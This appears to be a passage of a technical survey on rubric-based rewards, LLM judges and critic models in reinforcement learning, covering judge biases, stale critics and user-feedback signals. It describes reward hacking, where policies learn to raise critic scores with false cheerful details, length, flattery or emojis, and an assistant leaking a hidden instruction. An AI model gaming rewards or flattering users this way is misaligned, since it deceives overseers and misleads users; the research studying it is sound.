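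*Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (2026) attaches the penalty to the positive item itself. For several of its measures, an answer earns full credit for meeting an item, half for partly meeting it, nothing for leaving the point out, and minus half for getting it wrong. In one case with seven items, an answer met one, partly met three and omitted three, scoring 35.7 out of 100. If one of the omissions had been an error, the score would have been 28.6. This design avoids the need for a separate negative item for every fact, but the penalty for an error is always half the credit for getting the same fact right, however dangerous the error is.

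### Turning a rubric into a reward

Researchers first used these checklists mainly to test finished models, but *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used them to train a model. The team at Scale AI, a data company, collected about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science prompts with reference answers. A language model read each reference answer and wrote a rubric of 7 to 20 items, each labelled essential, important, optional or a pitfall. The policy, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, then wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and GPT-4o mini judged them.

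The team compared two ways of getting a reward from the rubric. In the first, the judge marks each item separately and a formula adds up the weights: 1.0 for an essential item, 0.7 for an important one, 0.3 for an optional one and 0.9 for a pitfall. It then divides the sum by the total of all the weights. In the second, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives the answer one overall grade from 1 to 10.

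The overall grade produced the best policies. It also requires fewer judgments: 16 answers with an average of 7.5 items need about 120 separate marks but only 16 overall grades. Gunjal and colleagues found the fixed weights brittle and hard to tune, but easier to interpret. A developer who adds up separate marks can see how many points an answer lost for a false statement. With an overall grade, the judge again decides how much each fault matters, although the list makes it less likely to miss one.

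Having the list helped a great deal. In one experiment, the team trained policies on about 3,500 HealthBench conversations and tested them on 1,000 others:

| What the judge had when giving its overall grade | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Only the prompt and the answer | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A model-written rubric, made without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A physician-written rubric | 34.8% |
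| A model-written rubric, made from a reference answer | 35.9% |

HealthBench uses rubrics, so this comparison favours policies trained on them. But the rubrics also helped on a multiple-choice science test, with a relative gain of up to 7% over plain grading. A single generic list for every prompt, with items such as "response is concise", did worse than lists written for each prompt.

Removing the pitfalls left the policies' score unchanged at 37.2%. Keeping only the essential items lowered it to 34.9%, so some of the other items helped. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that a model writing a rubric struggles to predict which mistakes the policy will make. One of their published examples supports this. It asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis, where the full calculated dose of 780 milliequivalents would be risky and about 150 is safer. The rubric gives 5 points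 for the safer dose, but its only pitfall deducts 1 point for not mentioning the risk of overcorrection, so there is no separate penalty for recommending the full dose.

The team also worded pitfalls positively, so that an answer earned points for avoiding misinformation instead of losing them for including it. When points are added up, this has the same effect on training as a penalty, though it sounds gentler. Suppose the insulin rubric awarded 8 points for inventing nothing, instead of subtracting 8 for an invention. Every answer's total would rise by 8, and the maximum would rise from 22 to 30. The fuller answer with the invented detail would go from 10/22 to 18/30, and the same answer without it from 18/22 to 26/30.

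The team trained with group relative policy optimization, which subtracts the group's average score and divides by the spread. This cancels out the extra 8 points and the larger maximum, so every answer gets the same advantage as before. The wording does change a published score, since 0.60 looks better than 0.45, and it removes the need for clipping. To make a fault matter more in training, the developer has to give its item more points relative to the others.

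### Rubrics written from comparisons

Rubrics have since spread to tasks that code can already check. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes rubrics that penalise spurious steps in mathematical reasoning, which a reward for the right final answer would not penalise. For open-ended work, a recurring problem is that models asked to write a rubric list many overlapping items.

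Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *CDRRM*, measured the overlap between rubric items by randomly deleting some from an existing dataset and retraining a reward model on the rest. Removing one or two items changed the model's accuracy, initially 95.65%, by at most 0.42 percentage points, so many of the items were evidently redundant.

Their own method starts with a pair of answers that somebody has already compared. A large model analyses each answer on the qualities that matter for the prompt, and must quote the passage behind every observation. It then writes a short rubric that explains why the preferred answer won. The model compares the two answers again using only that rubric, and the team discards the rubric if the wrong answer wins. For the two library summaries, this process should produce an item about the days the children's room is open, and leave out the late fees, which both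 summaries mention.

The team trained a smaller model on 3,000 examples to write such rubrics, then gave the rubrics to a judge that picks the better of two answers. An 8-billion-parameter judge with no extra training averaged 85.8% accuracy on three sets of recorded preferences, compared with 81.4% for a conventional 70-billion-parameter reward model. The conventional model scored higher on one set, 95.1% to 90.4%, but on the hardest part of another it got 44.8% right, compared with 81.1% for the rubric-guided judge.

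CDRRM's judge uses the rubric as a guide instead of adding up points. This avoids having to choose weights, but it also leaves the penalty for a false statement unspecified. Agreement with recorded preferences also doesn't show that a judge can train a better policy.

### Does the judge really check the item?

Adding up points only works if each mark reflects the answer. Judges' general biases, such as a preference for long answers, can affect these marks too, but rubrics have problems of their own.

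In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) tested whether the wording of a rubric item predicts its mark. They had a judge mark answers from four models using HealthBench rubrics, and trained a classifier to predict the marks from the items, without the conversation or the answer. The classifier did better than chance, scoring above 0.8 on some measures.

Some items are harder to meet than others, which makes this result less damning. Most answers will mention seeing a doctor and few will give an exact dose, so anybody could guess some of the marks. The team ran two further tests to separate the effect of difficulty from careless marking. In the first, another model wrote one answer that met an item and one that violated it. The judge gave the two answers different marks in only 37.7% of 493 pairs. In the second, the answer stayed the same and the item was reversed,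 for example from requiring something to forbidding it. The judge changed its mark in 16.8% of cases for one model's answers and 32.2% for another's.

A judge like that can't be trusted with negative items. It might mark both "directs the user to emergency help" and "fails to direct the user to emergency help" as met, so that the 10 points gained and the 10 lost cancel out. Penalties and positively worded pitfalls also couldn't be assumed equivalent, because that requires the judge to treat the two wordings as opposites. But the judge was Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that was already old by 2026, and the small model that wrote the test answers may also have made mistakes. Stronger judges probably do much better, and a developer can run the same reversal test on any judge before relying on it.

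A second problem is that a judge's marks can change when a developer saves money by asking for them all at once. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) compared the marks a judge gave to items one at a time with those it gave when it saw the items together. Qwen3-32B gave the same mark both ways to 88.7% of HealthBench items. Because a rubric has many items, though, all of the marks matched in only 36% of conversations. For a small Llama model, they all matched in only 8%.

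A mark could change with, for example, the order of the items. Random variation doesn't explain this, because the judges gave the same marks at least 98% of the time when they repeated the same task. The researchers also designed tests that lengthen the list or add irrelevant items from other conversations.

Their remedy, called SARA, trains the judge to reason about each item in a list the way a slowly updated copy of itself does when it sees that item alone. On HealthBench, this raised the share of fully matching conversations from 22% to 34% for an 8-billion-parameter judge but did not raise it for the 32-billion-parameter one. On a set of scientific questions, the share rose for both judges, from 22% to 59% for the smaller one. Because SARA trains for consistency, a judge that is wrong about an item by itself learns to be wrong about it in a list as well.

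In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) study how often a judge is right about a single item. They built RuVerBench, a set of 2,458 items, each paired with a research report or a record of an AI agent's coding work. Two groups of people marked every item independently and agreed on 90.4% of them, and the team then settled the disagreements. In one case, a coding assistant rightly refused to reveal a secret key but told the user about a hidden instruction while refusing. The item required the assistant to keep its hidden instructions private. The judge wrongly marked the item as met, apparently because it gave credit for the refusal.

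The team measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of a judge's accuracy on met items and its accuracy on unmet ones. A judge that always answers "met" would score 50%. Of the 18 judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best on research reports, at 94.7%, and GPT-5.4 did best on coding records, at 89.4%. Individual human markers scored 94.5% and 90.5%, so the best judges were about as accurate as people, and newer models may be more accurate. The weakest judge, an old 8-billion-parameter Llama model, scored 51.6% on the reports, which is close to guessing. The team had removed ambiguous items beforehand, so accuracy on an ordinary rubric is probably lower. OpenAI found something similar on HealthBench, where its judge, GPT-4.1, agreed with doctors about as well as doctors agree with each other, according to The Decoder's news report *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical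 benchmark*.

When a fault is rare, a judge with 90% accuracy can apply most of the large penalties for it to answers that don't have the fault. Suppose 50 of 1,000 answers contain an invented clinical detail, and the judge is right 90% of the time whether or not the detail is there. It correctly flags 45 of the 50 and wrongly flags 95 of the other 950. About two-thirds of the penalties are therefore wrong, and under the insulin rubric each one lowers an answer's score by 0.36.

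A bigger penalty increases the deduction for these mistakes as well as for real faults. Peng and colleagues found that a majority vote over several marks makes a judge more reliable, though each extra vote helps less than the last. Since a rubric has only a few large negative items, a developer could use the extra votes on those and mark the rest once.

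## How far can a critic model's scores be trusted?

The best critic models mark rubric items about as accurately as individual people do, but researchers measured this on a fixed set of outputs. Training is a harder test because the policy keeps changing and moves towards whatever the critic scores highly. A critic that agreed with people about earlier summaries can therefore reward the wrong ones later in training.

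### How closely do critics agree with people?

For pairwise comparisons, the usual measure is how often the critic and a person pick the same output. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports that on MT-Bench, a 2023 test of chatbot answers, GPT-4 agreed with people 80–85% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81–82% of the time.

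It is tempting to treat 81% as the highest score a critic could reach. Suppose, though, that one answer in every pair really is better, and that each person independently picks it with probability $p$. Two people agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2 = 0.81$$

This gives $p \approx 0.89$. A perfect critic would agree with any one person 89% of the time, and a critic that agrees 81% of the time is about as accurate as one person. The assumption often fails for summaries, because one reader wants every date and another wants a single sentence, and no single choice can match both.

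Disagreement among raters can also hide a critic's improvement. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trained the chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. In one experiment, three people compared each pair of replies. When the team tested critics against one of the three labels, chosen at random, an untrained critic scored 59.0% and a trained one 60.2%, so training seemed to help very little. On the pairs where all three people had agreed, the same critics scored 66.8% and 71.0%.

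Those unanimous pairs are probably easier than average, so 71% overstates the critic's accuracy on ordinary pairs. Critics trained on single, noisy labels did as well on the unanimous pairs as critics trained only on unanimous labels. A developer with a limited budget should therefore pay for repeated labels in the test set before the training set. Nie and colleagues warn that this may not hold for factual work, where the labels need to be right and not just typical.

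Scores need a different measure, such as the Pearson correlation, which is 1 when two sets of scores rise and fall in exact proportion and 0 when they have no linear relation. A constant gap between the scores doesn't affect it, so a judge that gives every summary one point more than people do can correlate perfectly with them while getting every grade wrong. Subtracting the baseline removes this gap within a training group, but the gap matters a great deal if the developer rejects every summary graded below 3.

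Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Reliability Harness*, had four judges score school essays from 1 to 6. The scores correlated with the target scores at 0.90 to 0.96 and differed from them by 0.23 to 0.48 points on average. But when a model paraphrased some of the essays without changing their meaning, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave these versions the expected score only 40% of the time.

### Layout, length, leniency and order

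The harness is an open-source tool from RAND, a US research institute. It alters an output in a known way and checks whether the judge responds correctly. The verdict should change if the edit breaks the grading rule, but not if it only adds blank lines, paraphrases the text, or makes it longer with the same facts.

On two of the three benchmarks where the team altered the layout, the judges did worse on layout changes than on any others, including paraphrases. No judge was reliable on every benchmark. The differences between individual judges mean little because most tests used ten outputs, so a single changed mark moves a result by ten points. The judges were also models from 2024 and 2025.

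The clearest sign of leniency came from 32 records of AI agents, which Dev and colleagues had edited so that 16 broke a rule and 16 followed it. Claude Opus 4.5 correctly judged 15 of the 16 records that followed the rule but only 11 of the 16 that broke it. Gemini 2.5 Pro was stricter, correctly judging 12 that followed the rule and 14 that broke it. Dev and colleagues cite Thakur and colleagues (2025), who found a general tendency towards lenient marking, but these results suggest that leniency depends on the judge. Dev and colleagues had planned to use Claude Sonnet 4.5 in this test but dropped it because its written reasoning often contradicted its score.

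Length biases judges as well as reward models. *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, a study of medical judging by Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), describes work by Alvarez-Arenas and colleagues (2026) in which language models preferred AI-written clinical answers to human ones. The preference depended heavily on length and wording. In one experiment, Alvarez-Arenas and colleagues paired long answers with unrelated questions, and the answers still scored well.

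Order is easier to control. A judge that tends to favour the first text it reads will change its choice when the developer swaps the two texts, so Stahl, Ziegenbein and Wachsmuth (2026), in *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning*, counted a win only if the judge picked the same text both times. This doubles the number of judgements. Eight answers can be presented in 40,320 orders, so Ansari and colleagues instead shuffled the answers for each judgement, then estimated the effect of each position and subtracted it.

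### Does it matter which number means "excellent"?

On a five-point scale, 5 normally means excellent. In *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) reversed the numbers so that 1 meant excellent, but left the descriptions unchanged. A judge that follows the descriptions should give a 2 to a summary it previously graded 4. Subtracting the reversed grade from 6 converts it back to the ordinary scale.

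Judges sometimes change a grade even when they see the same prompt twice, so the team measured that too and calculated

$$\Delta = A_{\text{floor}} - A_{\text{flip}}$$

Here $A_{\text{floor}}$ is the share of outputs that get the same grade in two ordinary runs, and $A_{\text{flip}}$ is the share that get the same grade in an ordinary run and a converted reversed one. On a set of summaries, GPT-4o mini's agreement fell by about 25 percentage points, from 90.1% between ordinary runs to 65.2% after the reversal. GPT-5.4's agreement fell by about 4 points, from 86.2% to 81.9%.

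In tests of seven judges on five benchmarks, the drop exceeded a tolerance of 2 points in 30 of the 35 combinations. Using a larger model didn't help much, and the 122-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 did worse than the 27-billion-parameter version on four of the five benchmarks.

In an earlier example, a judge graded both library summaries 4. If the reversal lowered the plain summary to 3 and left the other at 4, the choice of numbers would determine which summary training reinforced. Kim and colleagues suggest grading in both directions and averaging the results. This reduced the dependence on direction without making the judges agree less with people, but it requires grading every output twice.

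### Do judges favour their own output?

A judge that ranks its own answer first may be biased, or its answer may be the best. Ansari and colleagues separated the two by comparing how different judges ranked the same answer. Eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen answered 620 questions that doctors had asked in practice, and each model then ranked all eight answers without seeing who wrote them. The measure for each answer is

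$$D = (\text{average rank from the other seven judges}) - (\text{rank from its own author})$$

If the other judges place an answer fourth on average and the model that wrote it places it third, $D$ is 1. $D$ averaged 1.22 places, and all eight judges favoured their own answers, even those whose answers the others ranked low. Showing which model wrote each answer reduced the bias slightly, by 0.09 places, so hiding the names does not protect against it. In simulated consultations with patients, the bias was smaller, at 0.53 to 0.62 places.

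If a model has wrongly learned that a drug is safe, its answer will contain that error and it will then mark the answer correct. The same error causes both, although the result looks like favouritism. These figures also compare models only with one another, so any preference that all eight share cancels out of $D$. If all eight scored a model's prose above a doctor's, the measure would not show it.

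To detect a shared taste, researchers would have to ask the judges to compare models' work with good human work. They could use tasks from Epoch AI, a research group that gave models some of its own staff's tasks and graded the results against the standard it sets for employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes one such task, in which Claude Fable 5.1 drew a cluttered graph where a staff designer had drawn a clear one. A judge that preferred the cluttered graph would have a bias that $D$ can't reveal. Such a test would still be possible with newer models, since *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six in a later round met Epoch's standard.

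Other studies find a less uniform bias. Yang and colleagues had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro score answers out of ten, and treated two answers as equally good if their average scores were within 0.25 points. They asked the model that wrote one of the answers to choose between the two, and corrected for its choices in pairs that did not include its own answers. Among 20 models, they found bias both for and against a model's own answers, and more capable models were often no less biased. Some pairs were probably unequal, since human experts agreed with the sorting in only 79.8% of cases chosen to be close. Asking judges to compare separate qualities, such as accuracy and clarity, reduced the bias by 31.5% on average.

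*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) raises the possibility that judges often pick their own wrong answers because they can't tell which answer is right. It compared each judge's preference for its own answers with a baseline from models of similar ability. On a set of maths problems, correcting for this baseline removed almost 99% of the measured self-preference on average. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, a significant preference remained in 7 of 11 models. Both tests have correct answers, so the correction might work differently for summaries.

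If a policy's judge is a copy of the same model, it will tend to pass the policy's characteristic mistakes. For training, this matters more than whether the cause is bias towards its own outputs or failure to detect the mistakes.

### Are small trained scorers better than general judges?

Stahl and colleagues needed a reward for a policy that gives writers feedback on short stories. They trained three small scorers on 1,920 pieces of feedback that people had already rated. One estimated whether the feedback named the story's biggest problem, another whether it was specific to that story, and a third whether following it would improve the story. The scorers' outputs correlated with human ratings in the same dataset at 0.54, 0.87 and 0.65, respectively.

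The team later collected new human ratings to evaluate the finished policy. For overall constructiveness, the scorers' correlation with these ratings was 0.43, compared with 0.38 for an ensemble of judges. The square of the correlation is the share of the variation in human ratings that a straight-line fit to the model scores accounts for. That share is about 18% for the scorers and 14% for the judges, so both leave most of the variation in how people rated the feedback unexplained.

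A gap of 0.05 is small, and stronger judges might well close it. The scorers also benefited from learning from ratings of the same kind of feedback, and a developer with a new task won't have such ratings. Where ratings exist, though, a small scorer can at least match a group of much larger models, and it takes far less compute to run on every output in a training group.

### Why training finds the critic's mistakes

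Suppose a critic's score for an output is the output's true quality plus an error, $\hat r = q + e$. Even if the errors average zero across a fixed set of summaries, the summary with the highest score will tend to have a positive error, for the same reason that the winner of an auction has often overestimated what the item is worth.

The highest score in a group can substantially overstate quality, even when the critic has no average bias. Suppose each summary's score is its quality plus the critic's error, and the two vary independently, each normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The best-scoring of 16 summaries will then score about 2.5 points above the mean on average, with about 1.25 points coming from quality and 1.25 from error.

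Unlike picking among outputs, training on a critic's scores changes what the policy writes. If 2% of a policy's summaries contain a cheerful false detail like "seven days a week", and the critic misses the error but rewards the cheerful tone, this flaw barely lowers the critic's accuracy on a fixed test set. During training, however, each of those summaries gets a positive advantage, so the policy writes more of them. Once they make up half of its output, the unchanged critic misjudges about half of the summaries it scores.

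Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, express the problem as a sum, which in simplified notation is

$$\mathbb{E}[q] = \mathbb{E}[\hat r] + \mathbb{E}[q - \hat r]$$

The left side is the policy's average true quality. Training raises the first term on the right, the average score, but uses no information about the second, which becomes more negative as the critic overrates more of the output. The score can therefore rise while quality stays the same or falls. This can happen without any intent on the policy's part, because training reinforces anything that raises the critic's score, including extra length, a confident tone or wording that doesn't improve the answer.

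### Two critics that went stale

In late 2024, Meta's team retrained its critic each time a new batch of human comparisons arrived, and tested every version on every batch. In the comparisons below, people read a finished conversation and ranked alternative final replies. Random guessing would score 50%.

| Latest batch in the critic's training | September batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
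|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
| October | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| November | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
| December | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

Each critic scored above 70% on the batches it had trained on and roughly 55% to 60% on later ones. When people compared replies during their own chats with the characters, the September critic fell from 60.8% on its own batch to 50% to 51% on the next three, no better than guessing.

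Noisy labels can't explain the fall, because later critics scored well on the same batches. The fall doesn't look gradual either, since the September critic lost most of its accuracy within a month and then levelled off. Nie and colleagues conclude that each batch has fairly distinct preference patterns. They had kept the instructions to raters almost constant, so the more likely causes are changes in the conversations and in the models writing the replies.

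Lin and colleagues' critic predicted the results of experiments rather than judging the quality of text. Their policy proposed changes to how a small language model is trained, such as a different optimiser, and the critic predicted how much each change would reduce the small model's error on unseen text. The critic was GPT-6 Sol, with the results of 100 real experiments in its prompt. The team could check its predictions by running the proposed experiments, so they could measure its mistakes without relying on anyone's taste.

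A wrong reinforcement occurs when the critic gives a proposal a positive advantage but the real experiment's result is below its group's average. With a critic whose records never changed, wrong reinforcements rose from 18% at step 16 of training to 46% at step 64 and 55% at step 128. By the end, the critic ordered pairs of proposals correctly only 37% of the time, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

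In one case, the critic predicted that a certain change to the amount of text per training update would help one family of models, with a reward of about +0.7 to +1.25. The actual reward was about −1.46. The critic's records included no experiment with that change, so nothing corrected the prediction, and the policy went from including the change in about 30% of its proposals for that family to including it in 79%.

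A critic that scores summaries may not fail at the same rate as one that scores proposed experiments, because an experiment can be unlike anything in the critic's records, while summaries of a library notice will mostly resemble one another. But the mechanism of failure is the same, and summaries are also harder to judge because no experiment reveals their true score.

### Refreshing the critic

In a second run, Lin and colleagues paused three times in the first 64 steps and once more before step 128. At each pause, they carried out some of the policy's latest proposals and added the results to the critic's records. The rate of wrong reinforcements stayed between 30% and 36%. The comparison with the first run is noisy, because the two runs already differed by at least 12 points at step 16, when both were still using the same records. In a cleaner test, the original and updated critics scored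 identical proposals. At step 96, the updated critic ordered 61% of pairs correctly, compared with 46% for the original.

Which proposals the team checked also mattered. The team checked the critic's highest-rated proposals by running them, because training was about to reinforce them. With these checks, the final policy's proposals improved the small models by an average of 17.1 on the team's scale, compared with 10.8 when the team checked the same number of random proposals. Random checks also did worse than starting the critic with 200 records and never refreshing it, which gave 14.8. One randomly chosen experiment succeeded on its own task, and the critic then overrated the same change on other tasks where it did harm.

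For the library, this would mean having people read the summaries that the critic currently scores highest and retraining it on their judgements. Meta's table supports doing this regularly. Adding the December batch raised accuracy on that batch from 61.9% to 74.2%, with almost no loss on earlier ones. The main drawback is the cost of new human labels. Checking only the highest-scored summaries would also do little to correct the critic's low scores for good summaries.

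### Combining critics

Averaging several critics helps to the extent that they make different mistakes. If each of $k$ critics has errors with variance $\sigma^2$, and the correlation between any two critics' errors is $\rho$, the variance of the average error is

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{k}\right)$$

Averaging the scores of four critics reduces the error variance by 75% if their errors are uncorrelated. If the errors have a correlation of 0.6, the reduction is only 30%, and adding more critics cannot raise it above 40%.

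Critics with self-preference each favor different answers, namely their own, which is why Ansari and colleagues recommend panels of judges from different companies. If one of eight judges ranks its own answer 1.22 places too high, the panel's average shifts by only about 0.15 places. A panel is much less effective at reducing a bias toward long answers or against human prose, because most of its members may share that bias.

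RAND compared automated grading methods and found that a single rubric reduced grading error more consistently than more complex pipelines did. In several cases, the rubric was at least as accurate as non-expert human graders.

### Limiting how far the policy moves

Stiennon and colleagues' penalty for moving away from the starting model is the standard way to restrain a policy. Training then maximises

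$$\mathbb{E}[\hat r] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the policy $\pi$ has moved from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy under this objective gives each output a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{\hat r(y)/\beta}$, so a smaller $\beta$ lets a difference in score have a bigger effect.

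If the critic scores the 2% of summaries with a cheerful falsehood 2 points above the rest, their share rises to about 5% with a penalty strength of $\beta = 2$, 13% with $\beta = 1$, and 53% with $\beta = 0.5$. The penalty would hold back a better kind of summary with the same 2-point lead just as much, so the right strength depends on how accurate the critic is. Lin and colleagues trained without any such penalty, and one might have slowed the rise in wrong reinforcements.

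Meta's team used this penalty and later also limited the win rate, which is how often a critic prefers the new model's replies to the old one's. Version 12's win rate on public users' conversations reached 70.7%, while earlier successful versions had stayed between 50% and 65%. In a live test, engagement per active user fell by 2.9%. The team now keeps the win rate below 65% and aims for 60%.

The next three versions stayed within the limit and engagement improved again. But the team had also changed its rater instructions and training data to correct version 12's overuse of emojis, so the limit may explain only part of the improvement. A threshold based on one failure is unlikely to suit other products.

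### Keeping a separate critic for evaluation

The version 12 failure was visible in the win rates before anyone looked at engagement. On internal testers' conversations, the win rate had dropped to 43.7%, so the critic rated the old model better, while the win rate on public users' conversations was at its highest. The team now treats a wide gap between the two as a warning. It also keeps evaluation conversations separate from training conversations, and evaluates with a second critic that compares two replies directly instead of scoring each reply by itself, as the reward critic does.

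A score from the critic used to train a policy can't reveal over-optimisation, because the policy was trained to raise that score. Stahl and colleagues reported their scorers' ratings of the finished policies, but also had three larger language models compare the feedback and asked people to judge it. Even a separate critic loses some of its independence if developers repeatedly use it to choose which version to release, because this favours versions that the critic overrates.

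A separate critic can also share the first one's bias. In the PrefBERT experiment, GPT-4 rated the two trained policies almost equally, although the human raters clearly preferred the one with shorter answers. GPT-4 was not used to train either policy. A developer therefore needs some human ratings of the current policy's output to check the evaluation critic, even when that critic was not used in training.

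## What do users' ratings measure?

Users' reactions to a deployed model give the company some free human judgements of its current output. But users choose which outputs to rate, and they react to the whole experience, including how much work it took and whether they liked what they were told. A rating therefore measures the quality of the text only indirectly.

### Who reacts, when and how often?

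*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) counted heart reactions to Meta AI, Meta's general chatbot. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) counted thumb ratings in Cider Chat, a chat tool for software developers, and *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) counted them in a tool that comments on research papers. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) examined what users wrote back to chatbots in two public collections of conversations.

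| Signal | Who gives it, and when | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Heart reaction | Users who hold a finger on a reply and pick the emoji, often to end a chat warmly | About 0.1% of Meta AI's messages |
| Thumbs-up or thumbs-down | Users who click a button beside an output | 0.6% of turns in Cider Chat, 2.5% of comments in the paper-review tool |
| Written complaint or praise | Users who reply, mostly when they want something better | More than half of users' later messages in the public chats, with little praise |
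| Continued conversation | Everyone, by replying or leaving. Meta counted replies within ten minutes | Every output gets a value |
| Accepted or persistent edit | Everyone who sees a suggestion, by taking it or not, and later by keeping or deleting it | Every suggestion gets a value |

The signals available for every output are also the most ambiguous. For example, users may continue a conversation because the answer was wrong. A reader might write back to say that the children's room was locked on Saturday, while one who got the right opening days leaves. The paper-review tool's "resolve" button, meant for marking a comment as dealt with, was similarly ambiguous. Users resolved 24% of the comments they had voted up and 41% of those they had voted down, so some were probably using the button to dismiss comments. A developer who counted every resolved comment as a success would reward some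 that users had rejected.

The balance of praise and complaints also depends on how users give feedback. Users of the paper-review tool cast 407 upvotes and 283 downvotes, but users of the public chatbots seldom wrote praise. One likely reason is that a written complaint, unlike praise, can get the user a better answer. Liu and colleagues also count rephrasing a request or asking for more detail as negative feedback, so many of these complaints are mild.

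### What does silence mean?

At a rate of 0.1%, 999 of every 1,000 messages get no heart. The user may have liked the message and moved on, disliked it and left, or never discovered that the reaction exists. Han and colleagues labelled a reply 1 if it got a heart and 0 if it didn't, and trained a model to predict the label. If only people who like a reply give it a heart, such a model estimates

$$P(\text{heart}) = P(\text{liked}) \times P(\text{heart} \mid \text{liked})$$

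How often users give a heart to a response they like depends on the topic and the mood as well as on quality. Suppose users like 90% of a model's library summaries and give a heart to 1 in 1,000 of the ones they like. They like only 60% of its birthday messages but give a heart to 1 in 100 of those. The chance of a heart is then 0.09% for a summary and 0.6% for a birthday message, so birthday messages score almost seven times as high even though users like fewer of them. Hearts on Meta AI did cluster in emotional bonding, recommendations and personal writing. The trained model also gave low scores to some appropriate refusals, since people rarely give a heart to a refusal, and filtering the training data barely helped.

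Leaving silence out is a different choice with a different bias. It can't work with hearts alone, because every remaining example would be positive. With thumbs, the developer can take the share of votes that are positive. If a share $q$ of users are satisfied, a fraction $a$ of them vote up, and a fraction $b$ of the dissatisfied vote down, then

$$\text{positive share of votes} = \frac{qa}{qa + (1-q)b}$$

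If 80% of users are satisfied, and satisfied and dissatisfied users are equally likely to vote, 80% of votes will be positive. If 1% of satisfied users and 3% of dissatisfied users vote, the positive share drops to 57%. It still ranks two versions of a summariser correctly as long as each group's voting rate is the same for both versions.

Counting silence as negative also erases the difference between a thumbs-down and no vote, because both become 0. Nearly all the "bad" examples are then outputs that nobody rated. A developer who wants thumbs-downs to count for more has to separate the two first, or the extra weight will go mostly to unrated outputs.

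### Do ratings predict whether users come back?

Han and colleagues chose hearts as their signal partly because hearts were associated with retention, which they defined as still being active 8 to 14 days after first using Meta AI. They ran a logistic regression of retention on users' first-day ratings, controlling for factors such as how many prompts each user sent and how often they generated images that day. The last column below applies the results to a hypothetical user who would otherwise have a 30% chance of staying.

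| First-day signal | Odds ratio for a ten-point rise | Chance of staying, from 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Hearts | 1.08 | 31.6% |
| Thumbs-up | 1.05 | 31.0% |
| Thumbs-down | 0.93 | 28.5% |

The odds are the chance of staying divided by the chance of leaving, so a 30% chance of staying corresponds to odds of 0.43. Multiplying those odds by 1.08 gives 0.46, or a 31.6% chance. On a logarithmic scale, where a rise and a fall are comparable, the thumbs-down coefficient is about 1.5 times the size of the thumbs-up one. This ratio alone does not show that a thumbs-down should count 1.5 times as much in training.

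The regression can't support that conclusion because it compares users, while training compares outputs. People who already enjoy chatbots may both send more hearts and come back more often, whatever the model writes. Controlling for the number of prompts removes some of this difference in enthusiasm, but probably not all. A ten-point rise is also a much larger relative change for a reaction that about one message in a thousand receives than for a more common signal. All three results are statistically significant, which shows that each ratio differs from 1 but not that hearts predict retention better than thumbs do.

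Even a causal effect on retention would not determine the right weight for a thumbs-down. That weight depends on how reliably a thumbs-down identifies a bad output and how the update changes the policy, and retention data measure neither. People may also return to a model because it flatters them.

### Four biases in models that predict thumbs

Nie and colleagues trained models to predict how users would react to Meta's chat characters. In a small study, predictions of thumbs-up and of continuation mostly favored the same versions as the team's main critic, which had learned from paid raters. The team still judged these models unsuitable as a direct reward for reinforcement learning because of four biases.

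User feedback can be delayed. Users often skip the thumbs-up when the model asks a clarifying question and react only to the answer that follows. If a reader asks when the library is open and the model asks which room they mean, the question gets no thumbs-up, even though it makes the next answer more useful. As a result, the trained models tended to give wordy replies rather than ask clarifying questions.

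Users also tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and good wishes are common. Training on these reactions can reward flattery in the closing messages instead of the help that came before it. Han and colleagues saw the same pattern with heart reactions. Messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive one.

The ratio of positive to negative reactions varies with what people are doing, for example between romantic role-play and image generation. A model can therefore predict thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings fairly well by recognising the activity, without assessing the reply. It can also rely on how happy the user seemed in earlier turns. A user who was delighted with a book recommendation may give the next reply a thumbs-up even if it contains a factual error.

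All candidate replies to a message share the same activity and history, so subtracting each prompt's baseline cancels any bonus for those. Any bonus for farewells, flattery or length remains, because these differ between candidates. The predictor may also still have learned little about the replies themselves.

### A writing assistant that improved essays and got lower ratings

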